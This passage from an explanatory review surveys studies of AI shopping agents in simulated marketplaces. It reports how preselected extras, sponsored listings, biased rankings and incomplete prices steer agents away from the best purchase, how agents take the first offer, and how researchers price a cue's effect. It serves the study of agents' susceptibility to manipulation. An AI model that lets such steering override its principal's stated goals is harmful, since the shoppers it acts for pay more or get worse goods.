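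Warnings can make these tests less informative about whether an agent infers its principal's interests. One defence in *DECEPTICON* (2025), another test of deceptive designs, is a warning that the site adds unrequested items to the cart, with an instruction to remove them. An agent that then removes a protection plan is following that instruction and needn't have worked out that its principal would rather not pay.

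Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, measured the effect of preselected extras when the principal's goal was clear. They built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote requests that each had a single best product, such as a request for the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. In their general store, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product in all 60 control runs. When preselected extras and upgrades were the only form of steering, it failed to buy the best product in one to six of 60 runs.

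In the simulated grocery store, where the request stated no preference, agents kept about nine in ten preselected products. The contrast with CAVEAT suggests that a stated goal protects the principal well, but the two experiments also used different kinds of defaults. The grocery store preselected one of two competing products, while CAVEAT's marketplaces mostly preselected additions to a product that the agent still had to find. CAVEAT's scoring may also miss some harm, because an order counts as a success if it includes the best product in a version that meets the request. An agent that also bought a needless extra within the budget might still pass.

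### Stated goals in a marketplace that steers

Other forms of steering worsened agents' choices more in CAVEAT. In tests of one form at a time with the same model, sponsored listings reduced how often the agent bought the best product from 100% to 63%, a biased ranking reduced it to 75%, and prices that initially left out part of the cost reduced it to 83%. With all eight forms active, agents from five model families bought the best product in 17.3% of runs across the nine marketplaces, compared with 78.6% in a control version with the same products, facts and requests.

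The 78.6% shows that the agents could usually use the goal when nobody steered them, so failing to use it can't explain most of the drop. One experiment moved a worse product into a sponsored position. In its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. In the sponsored position, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that prominence changes how agents treat a product after they have seen it. Agents may instead have bought the sponsored product before they had seen anything better. That seems to have happened in a harder version of the task, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of control runs and in none of 50 runs with steering. In every failed run it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements.

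Tests of remedies also support the no-comparison explanation better than neglect. Li and colleagues had the model write down the user's requirements and preferences before it started browsing, and kept that list fixed. On the harder tasks, the list alone raised the rate of best purchases from 0% to only 6.7%. A tool for checking whether the model had searched enough and whether any facts were missing raised it to 66.7%, and the two together raised it to 80%. If the agents had mainly forgotten the goal, the list should have helped more. These figures come from only about 15 runs each, on tasks chosen to require a long search.

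Agents did distort the goal in one way. When a request named two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the first as more important. Across five types of product, it bought the product that was best on the first-named preference, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the researchers reversed the order. This reading has some basis, since people often mention the most important thing first, but the request gave neither preference priority. The behavior resembles the rule-like response to user profiles in ABxLab, where one preference overrode the others.

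### Taking the first offer

A similar problem appears when sellers make offers directly to an agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, while other agents represented the businesses. Each customer's agent had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, so the goal was clearly stated.

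The researchers measure how well a purchase serves the customer with

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose Alice wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the average price is $11. Her value is $22, so a suitable restaurant that charges $11 gives her a utility of $11. One that charges the same but has no live music gives her −$11.

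Agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

An agent loses by not waiting for other offers, because utility depends on price but not on speed. Suppose three suitable restaurants will make offers averaging $11, with a standard deviation of $1.50. The lowest offer will be about $1.27 below the average, so an agent that always takes the first offer pays about that much more per meal than it needs to. If the first restaurant lacks live music, the loss is far greater.

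These sums are losses the habit could cause, not losses that occurred in the experiment. In a related test of whether agents prefer the first search result, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses. If the offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing when an agent took the first one, but an agent that hadn't read the others couldn't have known that.

When agents received 100 search results instead of three, total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept their early offers. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o had the smallest loss even though it was among the models most inclined to take the first offer. How well a model chose which businesses to contact probably mattered more.

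A strong habit of taking the first offer also makes it hard to learn what an agent wants. If an agent would take the first hotel at any price, its choice doesn't show how it values price or quality. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, therefore tests for this habit before inferring a model's preferences.

### Measuring what a cue costs the principal

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a way to compare such failures in money. It measures a marketing cue by how much more an agent will pay for a product that has it. If an agent is equally likely to buy a plain kettle for $20 and one with a "best seller" badge for $23, the badge is worth $3. The order of the products also has to vary, because the agents in that study strongly favoured whichever option came first.

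In a simple model of choice, the premium is

premium = effect of the cue ÷ effect of one dollar

A large premium can therefore mean either that the agent responds strongly to the badge or that it gives little weight to price. For this reason, *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns against ranking models by their premiums alone. The principal pays the same amount in both cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that responds too strongly to the badge needs to give it less weight, while one that gives too little weight to price may only need to be told that its principal is short of money.

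The same method could show whether the agent drops a goal or lets other considerations outweigh it. If a frugal shopper's agent buys the kettle with the badge at $23 but not at $30, it is still weighing the price. If it buys that kettle at any price, the shopper's frugality no longer affects its choice.

Researchers could also test whether agents infer a shopper's interests by measuring the premium in three versions of the same request: one with no mention of money, one with a tight budget, and one in which the shopper mentions that she lost her job last month. Suppose the premium is $6 with no mention of money and $1 with the stated budget. If it also falls to about $1 when she mentions losing her job, the agent has inferred what she needs. If it stays at $6, the agent follows stated preferences but doesn't consider the interests behind them.
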